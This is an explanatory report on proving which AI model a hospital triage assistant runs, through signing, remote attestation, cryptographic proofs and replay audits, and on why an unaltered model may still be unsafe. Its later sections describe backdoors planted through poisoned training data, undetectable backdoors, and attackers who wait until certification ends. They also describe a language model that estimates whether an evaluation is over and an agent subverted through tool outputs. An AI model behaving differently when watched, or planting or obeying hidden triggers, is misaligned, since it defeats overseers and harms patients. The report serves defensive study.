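Modern processors can give the hospital proof of which model is answering its nurses. A chip in the provider's server can compute a fingerprint of the loaded software and weights and sign it with a key that the provider can't copy. The hospital then compares the fingerprint with the one its regulator approved.

An operator can now prove which model is running, even when the model is large, and doing so slows the model by only a few per cent. A matching fingerprint shows only that the approved weights are running, so someone must have checked beforehand whether those weights are any good.

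### How the wrong weights get into use

The weights sit in files on the provider's storage, where an employee or an intruder with administrator access could replace them. Someone could also alter a copy on its way from the developer to a cloud company, repository or customer. An attacker can even swap the weights while the server loads them into memory. The security firm Trail of Bits mentions its own attack of this kind in *PCC* (2024). An inspector who hashed only the file on disk could miss such a swap.

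When the wrong model is running, often no attacker is involved. Staff can deploy the wrong version by mistake, and some hosts serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise without disclosing it.

Banerjee and Aarne expect attackers to concentrate on poisoning the training data. If they are right, proving which model is running addresses the smaller part of the tampering problem, because a poisoned model is already corrupt when the regulator approves it. Such proof would still catch mistakes, cheaper models swapped in for the approved one, and edits by insiders, all of which a hospital is probably more likely to face than sabotage by a foreign state.

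### Hashes and signatures

The triage model has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A typical hash of them is 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash.

The hospital also needs a correct hash to compare with. If it copies one from the web page that offers the model, an attacker who could replace the file could probably replace the hash too. The developer can solve this by digitally signing the hash with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the developer signed that exact hash.

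*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for signing models. The developer lists the hash of every file in a release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs the list. A hospital that downloads the model checks the signature, then hashes each file and compares the result with the list. If someone has altered a weight, that file's hash won't match, and if they have also changed the list to hide this, the signature check will fail.

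The hospital must also specify whose signature it expects, because an attacker can sign a tampered model with their own key and produce a valid signature. Busy staff may skip such checks, so *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from Sigstore, a project that makes signing tools, proposes that repositories check the signature when a developer uploads a model and that training software automatically sign each model when saving it.

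A check at download can detect changes made to the model in transit, but not changes made during the following months on a hospital's disk. The server should therefore check again whenever it loads the model, and hash the same bytes it puts into memory. Otherwise an attacker could swap the file between the check and the loading.

After that, the operator can repeat the check periodically. At two gigabytes per second, hashing the triage model takes 70 seconds, so a nightly check would use very little computing time. Random times are better than fixed ones, because an attacker who knew the schedule could put the original file back just before each check. Checks of the files still miss changes made in memory. And if the provider runs them on its own servers, the hospital has to trust the provider to report the result truthfully.

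### Compressed copies

People who run open-weight models on their own machines usually run a compressed copy, often made by a third party, instead of the files the developer signed. The copy stores each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The third party can sign the copy, but that signature proves only who made it, not that they made it faithfully.

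An outsider could check whether a compressed model came from the original weights by compressing those weights again and comparing the files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face. None included enough information for an outsider to recreate its file exactly. All of them lacked a description of the build environment, such as the compiler settings. The build environment affects how the computer rounds numbers, so two honest people who compress the same model can end up with different files.

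Compressed model files are hard to recreate mostly because of poor record-keeping. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings and recreated seven of eight files bit for bit. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested and worsened a standard measure of model quality by only 0.06%. Makers of compressed models should adopt this setting.

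Accepting near matches instead of exact ones would let attackers make some changes undetected. In the experiments, someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights at random and the changes would look like harmless rounding differences, while the statistical test missed a targeted edit. A hospital that runs a compressed model should therefore get approval for that exact file and use the file's own hash.

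### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets the hospital check a server that it can't touch. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor with encrypted memory that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter. For the triage assistant, it could work like this:

1. The hospital's software sends the server a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old reply.
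2. The processor has already hashed the software that it loaded at start-up. That software hashes the weights, the system prompt and the filter settings before using them.
3. The chip signs these measurements together with the random number, using a key that never leaves the hardware.
4. A verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares each measurement with its approved value.
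5. If everything matches, the hospital's software encrypts the nurse's note so that only this server can read it, and sends it.

Without the encryption in the last step, the provider could let an honest server answer the check and a different one answer the nurse.

The hardware combines the measurements into a chain:

$$M_i = H(M_{i-1} \,\|\, H(x_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is the item the server has just loaded, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ means joining two values end to end. The hardware stores the newest $M$, which depends on everything loaded before it. An attacker who loads a malicious program can't remove its trace from the chain afterwards.

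Someone has to supply the approved values. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar design for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency signs and publishes a list of the approved model, prompt and scoring rubric. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list, because an agency that keeps its own could approve whatever it was running. The triage provider could do the same, so the regulator or its assessor should keep the list.

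Bicakci's system also produces a signed record for each proposal, linking the submitted document, the model and the output. An accident investigator could use such a record to establish which version of the model had rated a patient.

Until recently, the cost of attestation was a serious objection. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters inside secure hardware without graphics chips. It produced fewer than two tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000 on an ordinary graphics chip. As late as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) called scale the central limitation, because secure modes did not yet work across several graphics chips.

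*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of models on up to eight NVIDIA B200 chips with confidential computing switched on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed when answering requests. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% on four chips. Unsuitable software settings raised the loss to 30–40%, and training slowed by 10–13%.

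The researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so they have an interest in low figures. But they made their comparison on the same machine, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports similar slowdowns of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Neither figure includes the engineering work of setting the system up. Even so, a provider of a high-risk system can no longer reasonably cite the slowdown as a reason to refuse attestation.

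### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a service on this principle. Some requests are too demanding for the model on an iPhone, so the phone sends them to a server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the phone compares the server's measurements with a public log of software releases, from which nobody can remove an entry without detection. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers matching a release in the log can read it. If an intruder changed the software on a server, that server could not read new requests. Apple protects the integrity of the model files in the same way as the code.

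Phones enforce this integrity condition themselves, before any data leaves the device. Apple built it for privacy, but a hospital's software could do the same to make sure it was using the approved triage model.

In 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA and Intel chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the attestation of any component that could leak users' data relies on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's compromised keys would not be enough to fake it. Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware involved, and outsiders can check whether the ledger has been altered. Apple (2026) has published an Ernst & Young report on its controls over server setup from May 2025 to April 2026.

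But Apple alone decides what goes into the log. If it released a worse model, phones would accept it as soon as Apple signed it. A regulator that wanted to use this design would also need to sign each entry.

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, show that a program on an approved list can still secretly keep data. They built a small imitation of Apple's system with two approved image-processing programs. Both passed every check and returned identical copies of 27 photographs, but one kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, enough to reconstruct a small version of it almost perfectly. The experiment shows that attestation can't make up for a careless review before a program goes on the list. It is not evidence that Apple secretly keeps such data.

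Outsiders can do part of that review, because Apple publishes the programs that its servers run. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes a research environment where anyone can run the same software and watch how it handles a request. But Husain and Nguyen cite researchers who could not use rebuilds to confirm that the programs match the source code Apple has released.

### Releasing a key only to approved versions

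Attestation can also enforce permission without a person having to act on a mismatch. The owner encrypts the weights, and a separate key service releases the decryption key only to a server whose attested measurements are on an approved list. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes such a service, in which the owner writes a policy stating which measurements are acceptable. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the model's owner sends the weights only to secure hardware whose software the owner has verified, and the hardware won't run them if their hash differs from the audited one.

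Encrypting the weights restrains a cloud company or a customer, but not the provider, which trained the model and has its own readable copy. To restrain the provider, the hospital should encrypt the patients' notes instead. The key service would give each approved server a key for reading notes, valid for 24 hours. The provider could still run any model, but an unapproved model couldn't read the notes.

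If the triage assistant in the earlier example were patched so that the phrase no longer made it ignore chest pain, its weights would have a new hash. A key service that listed only the old hash would then lock out the repaired model.

| Day | Approved list | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Version 1 | The provider finishes version 2 and sends it to the assessor with its test results. A server running version 2 gets no key yet. |
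| Wednesday | Versions 1 and 2 | The assessor runs the 5,000 old notes and the dangerous phrase through version 2, then adds its measurement to the list. The provider restarts its servers one at a time, so the assistant stays available. |
| Saturday | Version 2 | The assessor removes version 1. Any server still running it loses access within 24 hours, when its key expires. |

The Saturday step matters because the developer's signature on version 1 and that version's hash remain valid for ever, so an attacker who knew the phrase could otherwise try to bring it back. Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit* that a verifier's policy can likewise reject versions of a software library that have known severe flaws. The same list can therefore require a system to be both patched and free of unauthorised changes, which a single fixed hash can't do.

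In an emergency, the assessor could approve version 2 at once, for a week, and finish the tests during that time.

If the key service goes down for longer than a key lasts, every hospital loses the assistant, even if nobody has tampered with it. The regulator would therefore need a backup service. Longer-lasting keys would give engineers more time for repairs, but they would also let a flawed version run for longer after its removal from the list.

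### Mathematical proofs of an answer

Unlike attestation, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in the chip's maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. After answering a request, it turns the model's whole calculation into a huge set of equations and generates a proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy those equations. The hospital can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the provider can't fake one without breaking the underlying cryptography.

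Generating a proof is extremely slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check the result. Long answers take far more work, and *DiFR* cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-parameter version. The hospital could act on an answer at once and receive the proof later, but no provider could afford the computation for every patient.

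The same paper on lightweight proofs describes a method that needs less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals only a small part of them for checking. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. However, the proof reveals some of the model's weights and is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, keep the full mathematical proof but apply it to only part of the calculation. They divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks, and the prover committed to all the values passing between them. After that commitment, the system selected the first chunk, the last chunk and three others at random to be proved. This took 1,259 seconds on a machine with two terabytes of memory, and checking took 46 seconds.

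If the provider had run a different model throughout, every chunk would be false and any sample would reveal it. But a careful cheat could confine the falsehood to one of the 161 chunks in between, and a single audit would then catch it with a probability of only 3/161, or 1.9%. Over $k$ separate audits of the same cheat, the probability rises to:

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{3}{161}\right)^k$$

The chance of catching a false chunk reaches 50% after 37 audits and 95% after 160. The random choice of what to check also has to come from outside the provider. If the provider could work it out from its own commitments, it could keep changing them until the sample missed the false chunk. In a test on the much smaller GPT-2, each such attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

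The proof applies to a version of the model that uses simplified arithmetic, which in tests chose the same next token as the ordinary version only about 85% of the time. A regulator that relied on these proofs would therefore have to test and approve the simplified version, and the hospital would have to use it.

### Replaying a sample of answers

An assessor with a trusted copy of the weights can rerun some requests and compare the outputs. Requiring an exact match doesn't work, because tiny rounding differences add up. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a model given the same input 1,000 times, with randomness turned off, produced 80 different answers.

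The method in *DiFR* allows for rounding but removes nearly all other variation. The provider and the assessor agree on a seed, a number that determines all the random choices. For each possible next token $i$, the model computes a score:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's preference for the token, $T$ is the randomness setting and $g_i$ is a random number that follows from the seed. The model picks the token with the highest score. The assessor recomputes the scores and measures how far the score of the provider's token falls below the highest.

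Suppose the provider's server outputs "routine", while the assessor's copy of the model gives "urgent" a score of 8.3 and "routine" 8.2. The gap is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If "routine" scored only 5.1, the gap would be 3.2, and rounding would be unlikely to explain it. The assessor averages these gaps over many tokens before drawing a conclusion.

With honest servers, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. On models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the method separated honest servers from ones using four-bit weights almost perfectly after 300 tokens, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method worked less well when the assessor had to accept several types of graphics chip as honest. In that case, it couldn't reliably detect a small increase in the randomness setting of the 30-billion-parameter model, although combining the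 gaps differently fixed this.

A second version compares summaries of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect four-bit weights. But a dishonest provider could write any answer and then run the right model over that text to produce matching summaries, so the version with a shared seed is better against deliberate cheating.

Replaying real requests might also expose a hidden trigger that an attacker added after approval. If the sample includes a note containing the trigger, the tampered server's answer should differ greatly from the clean copy's. *DiFR* did not test this. The assessor would also need access to patients' notes. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also checks only selected requests, but uses verifiable computation. It tests for substitutions such as running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in place of the 70-billion-parameter one.

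| Method | Largest model in the tests described above | Cost | What the hospital must rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation on graphics chips (Asad and Grunseid) | 229 billion parameters | About 1–3% of speed | The chip makers |
| Full proof (zkLLM) | 13 billion | Several minutes or more per token | Cryptography |
| Sampled proof (Lim and Yong) | 70 billion | 21 minutes per proof | Cryptography, and random choices the provider can't predict |
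| Replay with a shared seed (*DiFR*) | 30 billion | Nothing extra for the provider; the assessor reruns the sampled answers | An assessor with a trusted copy of the weights |

Of these methods, only attestation is practical for every answer from a large model. Replay is a good second check because it doesn't depend on the same hardware. Full proofs are best kept for small models or a few disputed answers.

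### What the measurement leaves out

The triage assistant also looks up the hospital's protocols and reads live laboratory results. An assessor can put a hash of the protocols on the approved list, but can't do the same for future laboratory results. If a renamed field starts coming back empty, every measurement still matches. An attested program could reject empty fields, and the measurement would then show that this safeguard was in place. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) similarly uses attestation to prove that a guardrail ran around an AI agent.

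System prompts are easier to cover because they are fixed text. They are also among the easiest parts of a system to change, and providers that attest only their weights leave them out. If xAI had included Grok's prompt in an attested measurement, and users' software had checked it, the unauthorised edit of May 2025 would have caused a mismatch at once.

The hardware can fail too. Someone with physical access to a server can defeat some secure chips, and a chip maker, or anyone who obtained its signing keys, could vouch for an insecure machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which result to trust. This makes a false result more likely to be noticed, but any one compromised chip could then leak the model.

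Correcting a typo in the prompt and replacing the whole model both give a new hash, so a mismatch doesn't show how serious a change is. A mismatch still justifies more than an inquiry, because the provider could have submitted any harmless change for approval beforehand. The key service should refuse the unknown version, and the provider should go back to the last approved one while somebody tests the change.

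### Connecting the model to its test results

An approved hash is useful only if it belongs to the version that somebody tested. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that let outsiders confirm this for its safety report. Schnabl and colleagues propose to solve this problem by running the tests inside secure hardware as well. The provider loads its encrypted model, the auditor loads encrypted test questions, and neither can see the other's material. The hardware then signs a statement that links the model's hash, the tests' hash and the score. When the hospital later uses the model, the server proves that its weights have the same hash.

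Their prototype answered 500 prompts from each of three standard question sets. The compressed model inside the secure hardware got 51.4% right on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. Part of that gap comes from the compression, so the hospital should ask for the score of the version it will use. The hardware can also sign a statement that a compressed model came from a particular original, which would solve the problem Liu and Tsai found.

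Imamura extends the idea to secret software, linking a running program to automated checks of its source code without revealing the code. The prototype only runs a simple security scanner on Python code, but the design could also cover model weights. Imamura warns that a developer could run many audits and present only the ones it passed. The regulator should therefore decide which tests count before the developer runs them, and require every result.

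## Whether an unaltered model stays safe

Even if the server's hardware proves to the hospital that the approved weights are rating its patients, those patients can still come to harm. Someone may have corrupted the model before its approval, or the tests may have missed a fault. Conditions at the hospital may have changed since the approval, or an attacker may have found a new way to fool the model. Every hash would still match in these cases because the weights are the ones that were approved.

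### Corruption before approval

An attacker can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off, by putting poisoned text on the public web, where developers collect much of their training data. Banerjee and Aarne report a case from 2025 in which DeepSeek trained its R1 model on text that a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" had placed in public code repositories. Users could then get past the model's safeguards.

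Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be impractical for the largest models. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which Banerjee and Aarne cite. They trained 72 models from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest model's training text, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the total. A larger model is therefore no harder to poison, and anyone inspecting its training data has far more text to search.

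Souly and colleagues studied a fairly harmless backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, and they did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with poison in 0.1% of the text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request. When a request contained a trigger that can occur in ordinary work, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 10.5% for a rarer kind of trigger. Without a trigger, the agents almost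 never issued the command. On general ability tests, the poisoned models of the largest size averaged 58.5% and a clean one averaged 58.3%, so an assessor who ran only general ability tests and requests without triggers would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

A poisoning rate of 0.1% is high, equal to about 100 million tokens here. But the attack still occasionally worked on the largest model at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the total in the earlier study's 250 documents.

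If a regulator approved a triage model with such a backdoor, the integrity condition would protect the backdoor, since nobody could remove it without changing the weights.

### Backdoors that an inspector can't find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that searching a model for backdoors before approval can fail even when the inspector is highly competent. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for judging loan applications. The company could secretly sell customers a way to get any loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the application.

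One of their constructions works for any such model. The company adds a hidden check that looks for a valid digital signature in the input and reverses the model's decision when it finds one. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature. Unless they can break the signature scheme, a tester who can only submit applications has no practical way to find one on which the altered and original models disagree. The proof doesn't cover a tester who reads the weights.

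The other construction does cover that tester, but only for two simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer. The company uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers the method starts from. To tell the result from an honestly trained model, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. The proof doesn't extend to large language models, so it suggests that similar tampering may be possible but isn't evidence that anyone has done it to a triage assistant.

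These proofs assume a dishonest trainer. An attacker who can only poison data has less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the trigger rule enters training only through the answers attached to poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training process. A rule too complicated for the defender to learn this way would also be too complicated for the model. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which an assessor usually won't have before the first attack, so the result is more useful to an accident investigator.

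Practical experience is also discouraging. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a programme on hidden backdoors in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) summarises its findings. Searching the weights for statistical oddities was quick and worked best on small models, but was much less effective on large ones. Working backwards from the model to the trigger worked better but took far more computing power. Nobody could be certain that a model was clean after removing a backdoor.

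The programme also found "natural" backdoors, which models develop by learning bad shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit some of these. A triage model could therefore have a usable trigger even if nobody had tampered with its weights or data.

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods with mathematical guarantees, but these depend on the correct answers having a suitable structure, which the urgency of emergency patients probably lacks. Banerjee and Aarne instead recommend several layers of defence: securing the developer's systems, auditing the training data, auditing the model, and monitoring it in use in case the first three have failed.

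### What a certificate can't promise

A finite test can miss a fault even when nobody is hiding it. If the triage assistant fails badly on one note in 10,000, a test on 5,000 notes has a 61% chance of containing no such note. A longer test would make this less likely, but it would not help against an opponent who waits for the test to end.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, works out how much harm such an opponent can do. The argument needs these assumptions:

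- Until the evaluator issues a certificate, the attacker leaves the system alone, so it behaves exactly like one that nobody is attacking.
- The attacker can tell when the evaluator has issued the certificate.
- The evaluator stops checking at that point and can't revoke the certificate.
- The attacker still has access afterwards.

The expected number of extra harmful events is then at least:

$$H\,(v - p)\,(1 - \gamma)$$

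Here $H$ is the number of unchecked cases that the certificate allows, $v$ is the rate of harmful events under attack, $p$ is the normal rate, and $1-\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable chance that a sound system passes. Suppose the certificate covers 5,000 urgent patients, the assistant normally misses 2% of them, an attacker can raise that to 10%, and sound systems must pass at least 95% of the time. The attacker can then cause at least 380 extra missed patients (5,000 × 0.08 × 0.95). The formula doesn't include the length of the test, so testing on 50,000 notes instead of 5,000 would leave the figure at 380.

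Singh compares this with cars whose software kept emissions within limits during tests but not on the road. The proof is simple, and it applies in practice only to the extent that its assumptions are realistic. The second assumption seems realistic, since a hospital can hardly hide that it has started using an assistant. Singh also tested a language model as the attacker, giving it only unreliable clues about whether the evaluation was over. On average, the model put the probability that the certificate had been issued at 7% during the evaluation and 74% afterwards.

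In another experiment, an AI agent carried out simulated banking tasks. Singh took 48 evaluations that had ended in a certificate and continued each one twice, once with an attack and once without. The agent violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of the 191 completed tasks without one. The attacker changed the text that the agent's tools returned, so the agent's weights stayed the same and would have passed any integrity check.

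The third assumption no longer holds under continued monitoring. Singh added a monitor that counted violations and permanently stopped the agent once there were too many to be due to chance. Although the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading, violations fell from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack.

Much of the drop in violations came from the assistant carrying out fewer tasks, an average of 12.21 instead of 24. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so stopping early explains roughly 70% of the reduction. The attacker may also have held back to avoid an alarm. In a hospital, this protection would mean that nurses sometimes had to work without the assistant.

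The monitor also needs a reliable count of failures. A bank can quickly see that money has gone to the wrong account, but a hospital may learn of a missed stroke days later or never. The hospital could have a doctor rate a random sample of notes each week without seeing the assistant's answers. This would reveal a general rise in errors but would almost certainly miss a backdoor that an attacker used on one patient a year.

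### An update to a neighbouring system

Keeping a system unaltered also doesn't protect it from changes made elsewhere. In the surgical hospital that Schnurr describes, a planned update to one vendor's risk score (System A) could disrupt another vendor's ward alarm (System C). The hospital's System D also uses C's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

Schnurr gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. System C treats a score above 10% as high risk. Its sensitive setting catches 95% of patients who deteriorate, and its ordinary setting 80%.

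1. Before the update, A gives 250 elderly patients a month a score of 12%, which is too high. C puts them all on the sensitive setting.
2. After the update, A correctly gives them 8%, and C moves them to the ordinary setting.
3. About 20 of the 250 deteriorate. C used to catch 19 of them and now catches 16.
4. D receives reassuring estimates for the three missed patients and may suggest moving them out of intensive care.

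A has improved, and the other systems haven't changed since they were assessed. The fault lies in C's 10% cut-off, which suited the old scores. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey, warns more generally that components can each pass verification and still fail together because their assumptions don't match.

The hospital could catch this by testing the whole chain on past patients' records before it accepts an update to A. Until then, C could use the sensitive setting for everyone scored by an unfamiliar version of A. The nurses would get more false alarms for a few days, but they would not miss those three patients.

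### Drift without any update

A model's surroundings can also change when no vendor has changed anything. Kolla and colleagues recount that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used sepsis algorithm began to produce more alerts, which probably disrupted care.

Researchers often measure such losses with the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has a condition above a random patient who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found that moving a model from community hospitals to academic ones lowered its AUC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. Shifts in the data on two blood tests lowered it by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. In *Multimodal Transformer–Based Electrocardiogram Analysis for Cardiovascular Comorbidity Detection*, the AUC of a research model that reads heart traces fell from 0.845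 to 0.715 on the newest tenth of the data, although the model remained fairly good at recognising common conditions.

The case closest to the triage assistant is more reassuring. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* followed a system that finds cases of self-harm in emergency triage notes, which its developers built using notes from 2012 to 2017. On notes from the same hospital over the next four years, the system caught 76% of cases, compared with 79% in the original test. A rule that forced the hospital to replace it every year would have brought little benefit and added the risks of a new version.

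*High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, 91% of which got worse over time, but cautions that this figure doesn't predict how many pathology tools will degrade. Drift is common, but its size varies too much for a fixed expiry date to be a good guide. The paper recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance and looking for the cause before retraining. Looking for the cause first is sensible because retraining a triage model would not fix a laboratory connection that had started sending empty fields.

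### Recalls of medical AI

Recalls show how often approved systems turn out to have problems serious enough for a formal correction. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA to the agency's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). The study counted each pairing of a recall with a device, so one underlying problem can count several times. Of these recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices that used the same route to market.

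Such early recalls suggest that many of the faults were there from the start, and the causes that makers reported fit this reading. Makers attributed 109 recalls to wrong diagnoses or measurements, 44 to delays or loss of function, 27 to physical and biochemical hazards, and only two to changes after release. An integrity condition would probably have prevented very few of these recalls. However, the count leaves out software updates that nobody labelled as recalls, so it may understate the problems that updates cause.

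Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The most commonly reported problem among the recalled devices was usage, which includes people not using the software as its maker expected, and checking the model's weights would not reveal that.

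Evidence gathered before approval seems to matter more. In the data from Ren and colleagues, makers or regulators recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. This doesn't prove that the studies prevented recalls, since the two groups differ in other ways. But Lee and colleagues also found more recalls among devices without reported validation. They suggest that clearances should lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Under such a rule, the triage assistant's permission would depend on new evidence from real patients as well as on unchanged files.

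### New attacks and the cost of waiting

Attackers can keep trying new methods on an unaltered model for as long as it runs. Reese and colleagues warn that newer attacks on language models use abstract ideas or the course of a conversation as triggers that older detection methods can't handle. A model that passed every known test in 2026 may therefore fail a new one in 2027, even if nobody has altered it.

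Suppose attackers discover a flaw in the approved triage assistant that causes 10 harmful outputs a day across all its hospitals. The provider has a patch, but a full review takes 60 days, during which the flaw would cause 600 harmful outputs. If the provider installs the patch immediately, there is a 2% chance that the patch is bad and causes 100 harmful outputs a day for 14 days, until someone notices. All these numbers are invented, including the last row's assumption that one day of tests would halve the risk.

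| Choice | Calculation | Expected harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Review first, then patch | 10 × 60 | 600 |
| Patch at once, review afterwards | 0.02 × 100 × 14 | 28 |
| Test for one day, then patch | 10 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 × 14 | 24 |

The first two choices are equal when the chance of a bad patch is:

$$q = \frac{10 \times 60}{100 \times 14} \approx 43\%$$

A provider whose patches went badly wrong 43% of the time should not be running an emergency department's software. With these numbers, requiring full review before every patch is a mistake.

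Waiting is safer for minor flaws. If the flaw caused one harmful output every ten days, waiting would lead to 6 harmful outputs, while patching immediately would still lead to an expected 28. The two options would be equal at about one harmful output every two days. An emergency rule should therefore apply only to flaws that are already doing harm or probably soon will. The result also depends on how quickly someone notices a bad patch. If nobody noticed for the full 60 days, the expected number of harmful outputs from patching immediately would rise from 28 to 120.

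The calculation covers honest mistakes but not sabotage. An attacker who got a backdoor into an "urgent" patch would design it to go unnoticed for 14 days, and an emergency route with few checks would attract such attackers. Before any server loads the patch, someone outside the provider's release team should at least confirm where it came from and what it changes.

### Emergency rules

Regulators have two main ways to let urgent fixes through. One is to exempt them from review, as EU product rules do for updates that count as maintenance. This works for a small change to a filter but badly for new weights, because a provider can't know whether they bring new risks until it has tested them, and under an exemption others might never check.

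The other option is to allow the fix at once and review it later, as FedRAMP does for cloud services. This suits AI models better. The provider should have to name the flaw and show that the patch fixes it, so it can't use the emergency route to release new features. The permission should also expire if the provider doesn't finish the review on time. Going back to the old version would bring back the flaw, so after that date the hospital should use the assistant only with restrictions, such as having the nurse rate each patient first.

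A provider can often make the repair in two steps. Within hours, it can add a filter that blocks the dangerous phrase and is easy to test and undo. It can then put new weights that remove the weakness through a proper review. The filter is only a temporary measure because, as Kaneko points out, an attacker who controls a more general trigger can replace each blocked phrase with a new one. If the hospital had to rely on the filter for 60 days, it would need to watch for new phrases every day.

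## Who is responsible when a system degrades

Suppose the triage assistant rates a stroke as routine and the patient never fully recovers. A regulator will ask which company had a duty to keep the assistant safe, and may fine that company or take its product off the market. The patient will want compensation, which is a question of civil liability. The hospital and the provider will look at their contract to see which of them finally pays. The responsible party can differ for each question, so the hospital might be answerable to the regulator while the provider owes the patient damages.

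### When a customer becomes the provider

Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists the situations in which another company, such as a deployer or distributor, becomes the provider:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
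- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A system's purpose can change without any change to its software. Schnurr describes a company that sends CVs and a job description to a general chatbot and gets back a ranked shortlist, which makes the company the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider if it gives every employee a general assistant and some HR staff use it to summarise CVs. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would turn many ordinary users into providers.

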